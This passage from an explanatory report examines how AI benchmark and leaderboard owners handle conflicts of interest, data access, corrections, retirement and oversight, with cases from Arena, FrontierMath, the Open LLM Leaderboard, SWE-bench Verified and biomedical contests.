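A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. Developers whose models run on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from their models' contests. Testing private variants also gives a company more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

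Old prompts are useful to a company because many of them are submitted again. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. In an average month, about a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word in January. In July 2025, LMArena began to limit the most frequently repeated prompts more strictly, which removed about 10% of votes from its calculations. That makes memorised answers less useful, but a company can still learn what kinds of question visitors tend to ask.

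To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model. The versions had the same amount of training, but Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
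|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The much-quoted 112% gain is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard. LMArena answered that the experiment was not reliable evidence of gains on Arena itself, because it used a static test and an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its ranking of existing models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation does not show that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much from human voters. For example, the AI judge, GPT-4o, might give high scores to a style of answer that people find tiresome.

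The experiment is still good evidence that Arena data helps a small model with Arena-like prompts, but it is less convincing as evidence of overfitting. The slight fall on the MMLU knowledge test shows that the gain did not extend to exam questions, but practice in conversation is unlikely to teach a model much law or chemistry. A fairer test would use open-ended questions from people who have never visited Arena. If the versions trained on Arena data did better there too, they would have become better assistants in general.

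Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the companies whose models are tested, "to help them improve their models". Its older policy capped this sharing at 20% of the votes. The current policy states no limit, so it is hard to tell from the rules how much a company learns from each variant it tests.

### When models are retired

Arena cannot keep every old model running. Under the rule that Singh and colleagues examined, it could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three companies offered a strictly better model at the same or a lower price. They pointed out that "and/or" left it unclear whether one condition was enough, and that it was unclear which price counted because many of the models were free on Arena.

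They found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the organisers' public code listed only 47 as retired. The share was 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for fully open ones. This is weak evidence of bias against open models. With about 120 proprietary models and 120 open ones, a difference of eight points could easily arise by chance under a neutral rule. Open models may also have been older or ranked lower, which would make them more likely to meet the conditions for retirement. The lack of notice is a stronger complaint, because developers could not contest a decision they did not know about.

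Retirement can also distort the scores. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one language model's chance of beating another stays constant, but the prompts on Arena change. Russian made up 1% of them in April 2023 and 15.7% in December 2024. A language model that wins half its contests in other languages and 70% of those in Russian would win 50.2% overall with the earlier mix and 53.1% with the later one, which would raise its score by about 20 points. If Arena retires it before the share of Russian prompts grows, its score will not include that gain.

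Singh and colleagues simulated the problem with four models and two kinds of task. Most of the first 1,000 contests used one kind, and most of the next 1,000 used the other. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order of all four. In a second simulation, with seven models, restricting which pairs could be compared put four models in the wrong places. In the extreme case, where two groups of models are never compared with each other, no amount of data from within the groups can establish how one group ranks against the other.

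These simulations show what could go wrong, but not how often it has happened. The researchers set one model to beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second, a larger reversal than most real models would show. They also did not find that Arena's own models had split into separate groups.

They proposed instead that Arena retire the lowest 30% of models within each of the proprietary, open-weight and fully open categories. That would protect open models as a group, but Arena might then retire a good proprietary model while keeping a worse open one. Arena kept similar grounds for retirement but now publishes a list of every model it withdraws from voting. Developers can check the list for their own models, though Arena still reserves the right to decide which models to retire.

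### Arena's customers and investors

The companies that Arena ranks are now among its customers. In September 2025 it launched a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with its users. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) reported in June that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay for what they use rather than a fixed subscription, so the figure projects recent sales over a year. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The investment firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round, and the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell took part.

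This is a conflict of interest because Arena has a reason to favour the companies that pay it, whether or not it acts on it. Those companies could take their money elsewhere at short notice. Arena also has a strong reason to stay impartial, because nobody would pay for its evaluations or cite its rankings if they thought the results were for sale. Arena's *$100M in eight months* describes the platform as "free and independent". Voters can use it for free, but its income depends partly on the companies it evaluates.

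There is no public evidence that payment has changed a model's rank. Singh and colleagues collected their data months before the paid service began, so the service cannot have caused the advantages they documented. Individually reasonable decisions, which a task owner with no revenue could also have made, explain those advantages better. Examples include accepting more variants from companies that had more and showing visitors the best models.

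Testing whether payment affects Arena scores would be difficult. If a company's scores rose relative to its results elsewhere after it became a customer, payment might not be the reason, because customers buy the service to improve their models and may have learned what voters like. Recalculating the ranking from every vote would be a more direct check. Arena publishes its ranking code but only some of its data, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not which votes Arena left out. Singh and colleagues found that the public datasets omitted the contests with private models.

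In the notes to its podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, TechCrunch asks how Arena's founders can be neutral when the companies they rank also back them, and mentions their idea of "structural neutrality". When Arena announced its October funding, it argued that the industry needs a neutral third party to measure how models perform for real users, as 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*.

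People use "neutral" in at least two senses. Arena mostly means that its rules are the same for everyone. One test of this is whether any decision about two companies' models would change if the companies swapped names. Singh and colleagues also want the rules to affect everyone similarly, which is a much higher standard. A company with more money will usually have more variants to test, even if Arena never looks at its name. Limiting private variants would bring the two standards closer together, but an owner cannot make every submitter equally rich. It seems fair to hold every task owner to the first standard, and to ask for the second where the owner can meet it without much effort or expense.

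Benchmark owners may also not be independent of the companies they test. ARC Prize, a non-profit, publishes its testing policy so that laboratories and the public can audit its methods. A non-profit has no duty to make money for investors, but it still has to pay for its benchmark, and the obvious funders for difficult tests are often the companies that want to take them.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

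FrontierMath is a set of difficult, original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a non-profit research group. Epoch announced it in November 2024 and kept nearly all of the problems private so that models could not train on them. Leading models solved fewer than 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper disclosing that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

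Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know this. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, said in January 2025 that Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. Later that month, Epoch wrote that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to them and most of their solutions. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

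Even if OpenAI kept its word, the arrangement gave it an advantage over its rivals, who had no access to the problems. Someone who can read the problems knows which fields of mathematics they cover and what form the answers take. A company could use that knowledge to choose between two versions of a model, much as it could with private scores on Arena, without training on any of the problems.

There is no good evidence that this is how o3 got its score. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. But Epoch used a newer set of problems, and noted that OpenAI might have given its model more computing time or better supporting software. OpenAI also released a different model from the one it had tested in December. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap between the two scores, so the gap doesn't prove cheating.

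Epoch's main remedy was to withhold the solutions to 50 of the 300 problems from OpenAI. If a model did much better on the other 250, that would suggest that access had helped. The test can detect only a large effect. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.067

or nearly 7 percentage points. The gap would have to be about 13 points before anyone could be reasonably confident that it was not chance. The two groups would also need to be equally difficult, which is most likely if Epoch picked the 50 at random.

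In 2025 Epoch produced a harder set of 50 problems, again with OpenAI's money, and withheld the solutions to 20 of them. This time the mathematicians and the public could know who was paying. Withholding a larger share makes the comparison between withheld and shared problems more even, but with so few problems it would reveal only a very large advantage. The benchmark was expensive, and without OpenAI's money Epoch might have had to make it much smaller. A contract that allowed immediate disclosure and gave every developer the same access would have avoided most of the trouble, although OpenAI might have been less willing to pay for the work.

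### Organisers who enter their own contests

Some task owners compete in their own contests. In a survey of biomedical imaging contests published by Maier-Hein and colleagues in 2018, only 6% of tasks had a stated policy on whether organisers could take part. This figure reflects only what organisers reported, so it doesn't show that they were winning their own contests. Many of those without a stated policy may have stayed out without saying so.

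An organiser can gain an unfair advantage without looking at the test answers while building a model. Suppose the pharmacy school enters a model called Hazel. Its staff know that the answer key always gives a dose without the word "daily" and, perhaps without noticing, they train Hazel to answer in the same way. If exact matching marks 12 of each rival's answers wrong for including that word, Hazel gains 3 percentage points on the 400 questions without interpreting leaflets any better.

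A complete ban on entries from organisers can exclude some of the best models, especially in a small field where the people who know enough to run a contest also build those models. MLPerf lets submitters help write the rules despite the conflict of interest, and relies on rivals to watch one another. A research group that runs a contest could instead split the work, so that the people who build its model never see the test data or the scoring program. If the group is too small for that, it can run its model as a baseline and show the score without a rank or a prize.

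The same distinction applies to organisers as to Arena and Epoch. Islam and Mohammed's study of their own employer's forecasts showed that a stake in the result does not necessarily produce a flattering one. When an organiser wins its own contest, readers should ask who could see the answers, who chose the metric and when, and whether the lead holds on data the organiser did not collect.

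## Correcting, updating and retiring a benchmark

After a benchmark opens, its owner still has to decide whether to correct wrong answers, add datasets, change the scoring software, re-run old models and eventually close the leaderboard. By then, people may have cited the scores in papers and advertisements or used them to choose a model, and the owner cannot withdraw those claims.

### Scores from two versions

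Suppose the pharmacy school finds the 20 wrong answers in its key and corrects them. On those 20 questions, Aster had matched the wrong key 10 times and given the true answer 4 times, while Birch had matched the wrong key twice and given the true answer 15 times. A new model, Rowan, then enters, and the school marks it with the corrected key.

| Model | Original key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
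| Aster | 305 | 299 |
| Birch | 302 | 315 |
| Rowan | not tested | 310 |

If the school leaves the old scores in place, Rowan ranks first with 310, ahead of Aster and Birch. Scoring all three models with the corrected key puts Birch first and Aster last.

Task owners who kept the models' answers can easily rescore them by running the scoring program again. They can add a new metric the same way if it needs only those answers. But if they add questions or reword the instructions, they need access to the models to collect new answers.

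Ma and colleagues designed Dynabench's leaderboard so that submitters uploaded a model instead of its answers. The platform could then evaluate the model on any dataset or metric that the task owner added later. Without these re-runs, a model from Dynabench's first round of data collection and a model from its third would never have answered the same questions. Ma and colleagues call the ability to evaluate existing models on new datasets *backwards compatibility*, and the ability to evaluate them with new metrics *forwards compatibility*. They thought that CodaLab and EvalAI could offer both in theory, but not easily or automatically.

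Hosting only helps with models that submitters are willing to hand over. If a company offers a model only through its own paid service, it can change or withdraw the model, and the task owner then can't re-run the old version. Somebody also has to keep paying for the server. Even when every model has been re-run, Dynascores can shift as new models enter.

The way an owner looks for errors can also favour one model. Suppose the school rechecks only the questions that Aster got wrong. Each correction then either gives Aster a mark or leaves its score unchanged, while a rival that had matched the old answer loses a mark. To avoid this, the school could also recheck a random sample of the questions Aster got right.

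This risk grows as owners use models to find faults. According to the newsletter abvx, GPT-5.5 helped to find many of the errors in FrontierMath that led to a correction in 2026, and GPT models looked much stronger on the benchmark's easier problems afterwards. The gains may be entirely valid, but they would be easier to trust if the check had started from another company's model.

### How leaderboards are run

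Few leaderboards have had a second major release. In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied 1,045 leaderboards for models with at least a billion parameters. Only 9 of the 479 whose release history they could check had gone through more than one major release, though some of the others were probably just new.

Zhao and colleagues found five ways of producing the scores:

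| Workflow | What happens | Share of leaderboards |
|---|---|---|
| External results | The owner or contributors add scores reported elsewhere | 61.6% |
| Central testing | The owner or a judge runs each model and marks its answers | 41.1% |
| Submitted outputs | Submitters run their models and the owner marks the answers | 9.1% |
| Pairwise comparison | People or AI judges compare two models' answers | 2.6% |
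| Direct judgement | People rate the models without running a test | 0.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about one leaderboard in seven used several workflows. Nearly all the leaderboards that relied on external results were on Papers With Code, a site that collected research papers with their code and scores. About 89% of the leaderboards hosted elsewhere used central testing.

How a benchmark owner obtains scores determines which corrections they can make. An owner who tests models centrally can test them again. One who receives model outputs can rescore them, but needs the submitters' help to add questions. An owner who only copies scores from papers can neither retest nor rescore, so a mistake in the answer key stays in every score on the leaderboard.

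Zhao and colleagues also looked for recurring operational faults, which they call "smells" after the programmers' term for signs of trouble in code. They describe eight types:

| Smell | An example they found |
|---|---|
| Confusing | HELM Classic did not explain why some models were greyed out |
| Deprecated | C-Eval's results on GitHub no longer matched those on its website |
| Inaccessible | Users of the MTEB leaderboard could not download one dataset for about three months |
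| Misdisplayed | Models vanished from a safety leaderboard when a user applied a filter, and did not return |
| Mismatched | Papers With Code listed HumanEval, a programming test, under image classification |
| Missing | GAOKAO-Bench had no scores for two of its question types |
| Redundant | KoLA listed two models with the same name |
| Unresponsive | KoLA's submission page did not respond |

The researchers confirmed 476 faults, of which 438 fitted these types, and 207 had been fixed by the end of the study. One leaderboard could have several faults, so this total doesn't show what share of the 1,045 leaderboards had any. The study gives no count for each type, but it does report how widely they were spread. Missing items turned up in all five workflows, and confusing ones in eight of the nine parts of a leaderboard.

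The sample leaves out the worst cases. Zhao and colleagues started with 379 leaderboards on Hugging Face and excluded the 101 that kept crashing, more than a quarter of the total. To reach leaderboard owners, they opened 1,485 discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face and got replies to 685. In 33 of the confirmed cases, the owners knew about the fault and had deliberately left it unfixed.

As a remedy, the study proposes a "Leaderboard Bill of Materials", a machine-readable record of each step behind a ranking, including the model and benchmark versions. For the pharmacy contest, a note beside each score giving the answer key version would have been enough to warn readers not to compare Rowan with Aster.

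### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face launched the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 and decided every change to it. Its researchers had found it almost impossible to reproduce published scores for several language models, because companies had used different prompts and settings and often released no code. So they tested every model themselves with one fixed version of EleutherAI's testing software.

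Scores on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard were comparable with one another but not with scores from elsewhere. When the leaderboard's results for Meta's LLaMA on the knowledge test MMLU differed from the published ones, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation code. The leaderboard used one version, LLaMA's developers had adapted another from the program written by MMLU's creators, and Stanford's HELM project had a third.

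Users helped to find a bug that had lowered some models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Hugging Face re-ran about 150 models. While the re-runs were still under way, a user called Weyaxi asked in *About GSM8K Scores* why scores were rising. The maintainers replied by explaining the bug and promised an announcement once they had finished. If they had posted a notice before the first score changed, users would not have had to guess the reason.

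In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard. Its blog post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons. Models had reached the human baseline on several tests, some had probably trained on the test questions or similar data, and some tests contained errors. The GSM8K test, for example, cut answers off at a colon, which penalised models that wrote longer explanations. The six new tests covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions.

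The aggregation rule changed too. The old leaderboard averaged raw scores, although guessing earns 50% on a test with two options per question and nothing on a test with free answers. The new one rescaled each test so that chance counts as 0:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

Hugging Face illustrated the effect with two models. Model A scores 0 on a free-answer test and 52 on a two-option test, and model B scores 10 and 40. On raw averages, A wins by 26 to 25. After rescaling, A's 52 becomes 4, and B's 40, which is worse than guessing, counts as 0, so B wins by 5 to 2. The reversal depends on counting scores below chance as 0. If B's 40 became −20, B's average would be −5 and A would still win.

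Hugging Face had tested about 7,400 models on the old version and did not promise to re-run them all. It started with models chosen by its staff and the community, and let users vote on what to test next. A little-known model could therefore have a score on the old version and none on the new. Hugging Face moved the old results to a separate site, the *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, so people could still check earlier claims. At least one user had to ask in a Hugging Face discussion where the old version had gone.

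The new version also had a serious fault in its mathematics test of 1,324 problems. A model had to end with a set sentence containing its answer, and the scoring program often gave no marks for a correct answer in another form. It could also reject 0.333333 when the key had 1/3. The maintainers noticed the problem because Qwen models scored far below the results their developer had reported.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes the repair. In February 2025 the maintainers replaced the program that scored the mathematics test and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. The average model gained 61 correct answers on the test, or 4.66 points. Qwen models' mathematics scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' almost tripled. Mathematics was one of six tests, so the average gain added less than a point to the overall score. The top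 four models kept their places, but many others rose by 200 places or more.

A strict answer format is reasonable if the owner is testing whether a model follows instructions. The leaderboard already had a separate test for that, so the old program counted the same weakness a second time in the mathematics score. Re-evaluating every model was the right correction, but it came eight months after launch. Anyone who had rejected a DeepSeek model because of its rank during that time would have had to return to the site to learn that the rank was wrong.

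The leaderboard closed soon afterwards. On March 14, 2025, burtenshaw posted on Hugging Face that it was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several others, arguing that sharing the work among many leaderboards was more sustainable than relying on one company to test every model. A user replied that the alternatives mostly covered large companies' models, and that Hugging Face could have kept the leaderboard useful by changing its datasets every few months.

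Testing thousands of models was a large job for one company, but independent developers lost a place where they could get their models tested under the same conditions as Meta's. The project, which tested more than 11,000 models, is now in the archive listed on Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page. Its replacement, Community Evals, stores reported scores in a system that keeps old versions, as InfoQ notes. Readers can see when somebody changed a score, but models are not re-run automatically when a benchmark changes.

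### SWE-bench Verified

Several organisations had some authority over SWE-bench, but none had full control. Its creators released it in 2023. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in a Python project. A model receives the report or request along with the project's code, and has to write a code change that passes tests it cannot see. The tests come from the project's own solution.

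As part of its safety framework, OpenAI used software tasks like those in SWE-bench to judge how far its models could act on their own (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). It worried that bad problems made models look less capable than they were, so it had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems. The result was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI reported serious faults in its own selection. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

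- In 49, the tests were too narrow and rejected valid solutions. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 26, the tests were too wide. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.
- The remaining 7 had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found difficult. The audit found faults in at least 16.4% of the full set. If no model could solve the 82 faulty problems without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. The audit would also tend to miss the opposite fault, tests that accept a bad solution, because o3 would have passed them and those problems would not have been among the 138 audited.

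OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned in training when the software's developers added that option. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

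To check more widely whether models had already seen the problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some problems. GPT-5 had the correct solution and might have revealed parts of it, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. But OpenAI did not report how many problems were affected for each model, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The experiment cannot establish OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement.

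OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs that models had already seen the problems. OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which one the industry uses. But some of its strongest evidence concerned its own model, and outsiders can check its examples because the code is public.

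OpenAI could decide what to report about its own models, but it could not close the benchmark, because SWE-bench's creators run the public leaderboard. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives results, using the 484 problems that work on its systems. A model that solves 387 of these problems scores 80%, but on all 500 it could score anywhere from 77.4% to 80.6%, depending on how many of the other 16 it solves. Epoch also made major changes to its scaffold in February 2026, so the same model may score differently before and after that date.

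OpenAI's announcement gave no corrected scores for earlier models, so the old figures remain in years of product launches. Removing the 82 faulty problems could change some comparisons. Suppose one model solved 400 of the 500 problems, including 30 of the faulty ones, and another solved 392, including 5. On the remaining 418, the second model leads by 387 to 370. If the leaderboard's owners had the full list of faulty problems, they could make this correction from saved results without rerunning any model. A model that had memorised solutions to the remaining problems would still keep that advantage.

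### When a host or owner leaves

A task owner can lose even a well-run benchmark when its hosting platform closes. CodaLab, Codabench's predecessor, stopped accepting new competitions in September 2025. It stopped processing submissions on January 20, 2026, as Letournel (2026) announced in *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server*. Existing competitions could still be read and downloaded, but owners who wanted more entries had to move to Codabench.

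The hosts handled the closure fairly well. They had announced it about a year earlier, and Codabench accepts the files that define a CodaLab competition, so owners did not have to start again. But people were still using CodaLab. According to Codabench's newsletter, users created 100 public competitions on it in 2025, its last year, and were still making nearly 200 submissions a day in December. Somebody also had to move each competition, and if the organisers had changed jobs or lost interest, its leaderboard stopped updating.

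Other hosts did less for task owners. The research institute Ai2 announced on its *Leaderboards* page that the site would keep showing past results after mid-May 2025 but would accept no new submissions. Papers With Code, which had hosted more than half of the leaderboards in Zhao and colleagues' sample, began to fail in early July 2025, and its team did not answer users' questions. HyperAI reports that an explanation came only on July 25, when Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face used a personal account to announce a partnership with Meta.

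A read-only archive preserves old scores but gives no way to score a new model. If the pharmacy school closes its contest and keeps the answer key private, nobody else can score a new entry or settle a complaint about an old one. If it publishes the key, outsiders can do both, but later models may train on the answers. The school could instead give another university the private key, the scoring program, every model's saved answers and a record of each change to the questions. The new owner could then correct a mistake and re-mark the saved answers from Aster, Birch and Rowan together, even if their developers had withdrawn the models.

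## Checks on task owners' decisions

A new owner can correct the pharmacy school's mistakes, but by then people may have relied on the old scores for years. Other checks work while the school still owns the task, and some apply before anyone submits a model.

| Check | What it constrains | Who applies it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the design beforehand | Changes to the metric or ranking rule after results are in | Owner, or a conference that requires it | Time before launch |
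| Re-ranking under other rules | Claims about who won | Owner, or anyone with the scores | Little, if the owner kept the scores |
| Quality checklist | Documentation, statistics and design | Owner or reviewer | Staff time |
| Independent assessor | Scoring and final judgement | Someone outside the organising team | Expert time |
| Outside audit | Wrong answers, faulty tests, unequal access | Outsiders | Expert time and access to data |
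| Disclosure | Hidden funding and early access to the test | Owner | Little money, but perhaps a sponsor |

### Publishing the design beforehand

If the school marks every entry before deciding whether to pool its 400 questions or average the two percentages, it can pick the winner, since pooling favours Aster and averaging favours Birch. If it publishes the rule before marking, it can't switch without people noticing.

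Organisers of biomedical contests used to leave much of their design unpublished. In *Is the winner really the best?*, an early version of the study that re-ranked the 2015 segmentation contests, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) listed 53 parameters that readers need to interpret a contest. They looked for each one in the websites and papers of 549 tasks. Organisers had published 64% of the parameters for the median task and 21% for the worst. Nearly all tasks had a published metric, but only 34% had a description of how annotators produced the reference answers, and only 15% had a stated rule on whether entrants could train on other data.

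In 2018, the MICCAI conference required organisers to submit proposals through a form covering 40 essential parameters and to fill in at least 90% of them. The 16 proposals reported a median of 100% of them, and none less than 98%. Earlier tasks had reported a median of 53% of the same parameters.

This is good evidence that organisers will answer questions if a conference requires them to. The comparison slightly overstates the form's effect, because no valid proposal could have fallen below 90% and nobody had asked the earlier organisers these questions. It also measures whether organisers report their choices, not whether those choices are valid. An organiser can complete the box for justifying the metric by writing "Dice, because other contests use it", and the contest may still reward models that miss small tumours.

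For its October 2026 conference, MICCAI's *Call for Challenges* set out a procedure that goes beyond reporting:

1. Organisers send a letter of intent in December and a full proposal in January. MICCAI rejects a design document without review if it is incomplete or differs from the one its online system generated.
2. MICCAI judges the proposal's likely impact, its relevance, and the quality and novelty of its design. Organisers can revise it after the first round of comments.
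3. MICCAI registers the complete design of each accepted contest on Zenodo, a public archive.
4. Organisers who later want to change anything, such as the metric or the ranking rule, must justify and document the change and get MICCAI's approval.

The last two steps constrain the owner most. Organisers can still correct wrong answers found after launch, but they can no longer do so quietly. Registration doesn't help if the original choice was bad, or if an organiser already knew which rule would suit a favoured team.

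The main drawback of review is the time it takes. Ten months pass between the letter of intent and the contest's session at the conference. MICCAI acknowledges that this schedule is tight for organisers who need to annotate a lot of data, and it offered early review to those planning a contest for 2027.

It is hard to tell how much the procedure has improved the contests. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) surveyed 241 biomedical contests held from 2018 to 2023, after MICCAI had introduced its form, and concluded that they lack fairness. But the survey also covered contests at other conferences and on sites such as Kaggle, so it does not show how well MICCAI's review works.

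Written descriptions of entries may not be enough to reproduce a contest's results. Reinke, Grab and Maier-Hein (2023), in *Challenge Results Are Not Reproducible*, rebuilt the algorithms from a 2019 medical imaging contest using the teams' descriptions of their methods. The new leaderboard differed substantially from the original. Task owners who want reproducible results should therefore ask entrants for their code as well as a description.

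### Re-testing the ranking after the contest

Publishing a rule in advance doesn't show how much it affects who wins. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines this for a contest that ran on Codabench in late 2025. Teams improved AI agents that answer maintenance questions about industrial equipment, such as which of a chiller's faults its temperature sensors can detect. One track tested planning and the other tested how well the agents carried out a fixed plan. Each track used 11 scenarios for the public leaderboard and 11 new ones for a hidden final evaluation. Of the 149 registered teams, 11 received a final rank.

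The organisers combined the results as follows:

track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × t-match

final score = 0.4 × planning score + 0.6 × execution score

The term *t-match* is a semantic-matching score. The public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, but t-match ran from 0 to 1. It should have carried 10% of the weight, yet it added no more than about 0.05 points to any team's score. Correcting the mistake changes the winner, and so does a modest change in the weights:

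| Scoring rule | Winner | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.227 |
| Without t-match | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.230 |
| With t-match on a scale of 0 to 100 | WaterLevel | 0.126 |
| With equal weights for the two tracks | WaterLevel | 0.398 |

WaterLevel would in fact have won if execution had counted for 56% instead of 60%.

Patel and colleagues then tried 80 combinations of track weights and t-match scales. The official winner came first in 44% of them, and the average Kendall's tau between the official ranking and the alternatives was 0.61. They describe the alternatives as plausible, but the weights ranged from 0 to 1, so some combinations ignored a whole track, and nobody would deliberately multiply t-match by 37. The 44% is therefore a poor estimate of how likely the official winner was to deserve first place. The result with the corrected scale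 is stronger evidence, because the organisers had meant to use that scale.

There were also too few scenarios to tell which of the top two was better. One more success on a hidden planning scenario would have added 1.1 points to the final score, almost five times the winner's lead.

The re-test did not cover the split between public and hidden scores, a choice that may matter more. The correlation between the two scores was 0.69 across 20 teams in the planning track, but −0.13 across 13 teams in the execution track. Patel and colleagues conclude from the execution result that public scores gave no indication of hidden performance. With 13 teams, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. But the public score was clearly a weak basis for 60% of the result. According to the published figures, BlueCube, which finished fourth, succeeded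 on 13 of the 22 hidden scenarios and Smart Maintenance Crew on 10. Ranked by hidden scores alone, with the same track weights, BlueCube would lead by 60.0 to 45.5. A difference of three scenarios is too small to show that BlueCube had the better agent, but the change in order shows how much the official ranking depended on the public scores.

Patel and colleagues recommend several changes for future contests:

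- put every part of a score on the same scale before combining them
- publish a robustness check beside the official ranking
- use more scenarios or give partial credit
- run the hidden evaluation from the start
- make each team share one account, or publish who submitted what.

More than half of the registered teams had listed several usernames, which makes a limit on submissions harder to enforce.

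They also compared their contest with a ten-point checklist for agent benchmarks that came out after the contest ended. By their own assessment, it fully met six points, partly met two and missed two, both about scoring. They think an audit of the scoring program before launch would have caught the t-match error. Scoring a hypothetical perfect entry would have been enough, since it should score 100 but scores 90.1 under the official formula.

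Re-ranking entries under different rules takes little work because it needs only the saved scores, and outsiders can do it too if the owner publishes them. But an owner who sees several rankings could then choose the one they prefer. To avoid this, the owner could list the alternative rules before the contest, award the prize by the official rule, and publish the rankings under every rule.

### Checklists and conference review

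Checklists cover more of the owner's decisions than a re-test does. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) listed 46 good practices, covering a benchmark's life from design to retirement, and assessed 24 benchmarks against them. Quality varied widely, even among commonly used benchmarks. Most did not report whether differences between models were statistically significant, and most did not make their results easy to replicate. Reuel and colleagues also turned the practices into a minimum checklist for developers and set up a public site that they can update with new assessments.

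Bean and colleagues found the same statistical weakness in a much larger review of 445 benchmarks. All of them came from articles at leading conferences, so peer review had evidently not required statistical comparisons. Bean and colleagues also wrote a checklist that focuses on whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure.

Neither study shows that owners who follow a checklist build better benchmarks. A checklist is good at catching omissions, such as a missing licence or margin of error, but less useful for judging whether an answer is any good. A total score can also hide a serious fault, since a benchmark could meet 45 of the 46 practices and still have a wrong answer key.

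Some faults show up only in the results. Two tests meant to measure the same ability should rank models similarly, which psychologists call *convergent validity*. Tests of different abilities should agree less, which is *discriminant validity*. If the school's leaflet test ranked models exactly as a spelling test did, there would be reason to doubt that it measured medical reading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to examine 56 AI benchmarks. This kind of check needs many models that have taken the same tests, so it can't be done when a benchmark is first released.

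Conferences can make parts of a checklist compulsory. In 2025 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors in its datasets and benchmarks track to put their data in a lasting public repository with a machine-readable description. Reviewers then received an automatically generated report on each dataset. Of the 851 authors who answered a survey, 58% said the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, and 16% had trouble hosting their data, often because their files were very large.

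Among the 155 reviewers who responded, 77% found the data easy to access, but 11% had judged the benchmark from the paper without looking at the data. The true share who didn't look may be higher, since only about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers responded and careless reviewers were perhaps less likely to do so. The rule ensures that someone can inspect the data, but a conference that wants to know whether the answers are right would have to ask reviewers to check a sample of them.

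### Assessors, auditors and disclosure

An independent assessor takes part of the decision away from the owner. In the protein structure prediction contest CASP, for example, assessors who did not organise the contest decide how to weight each measure. This works well if the field has enough experts who are neither organising nor competing.

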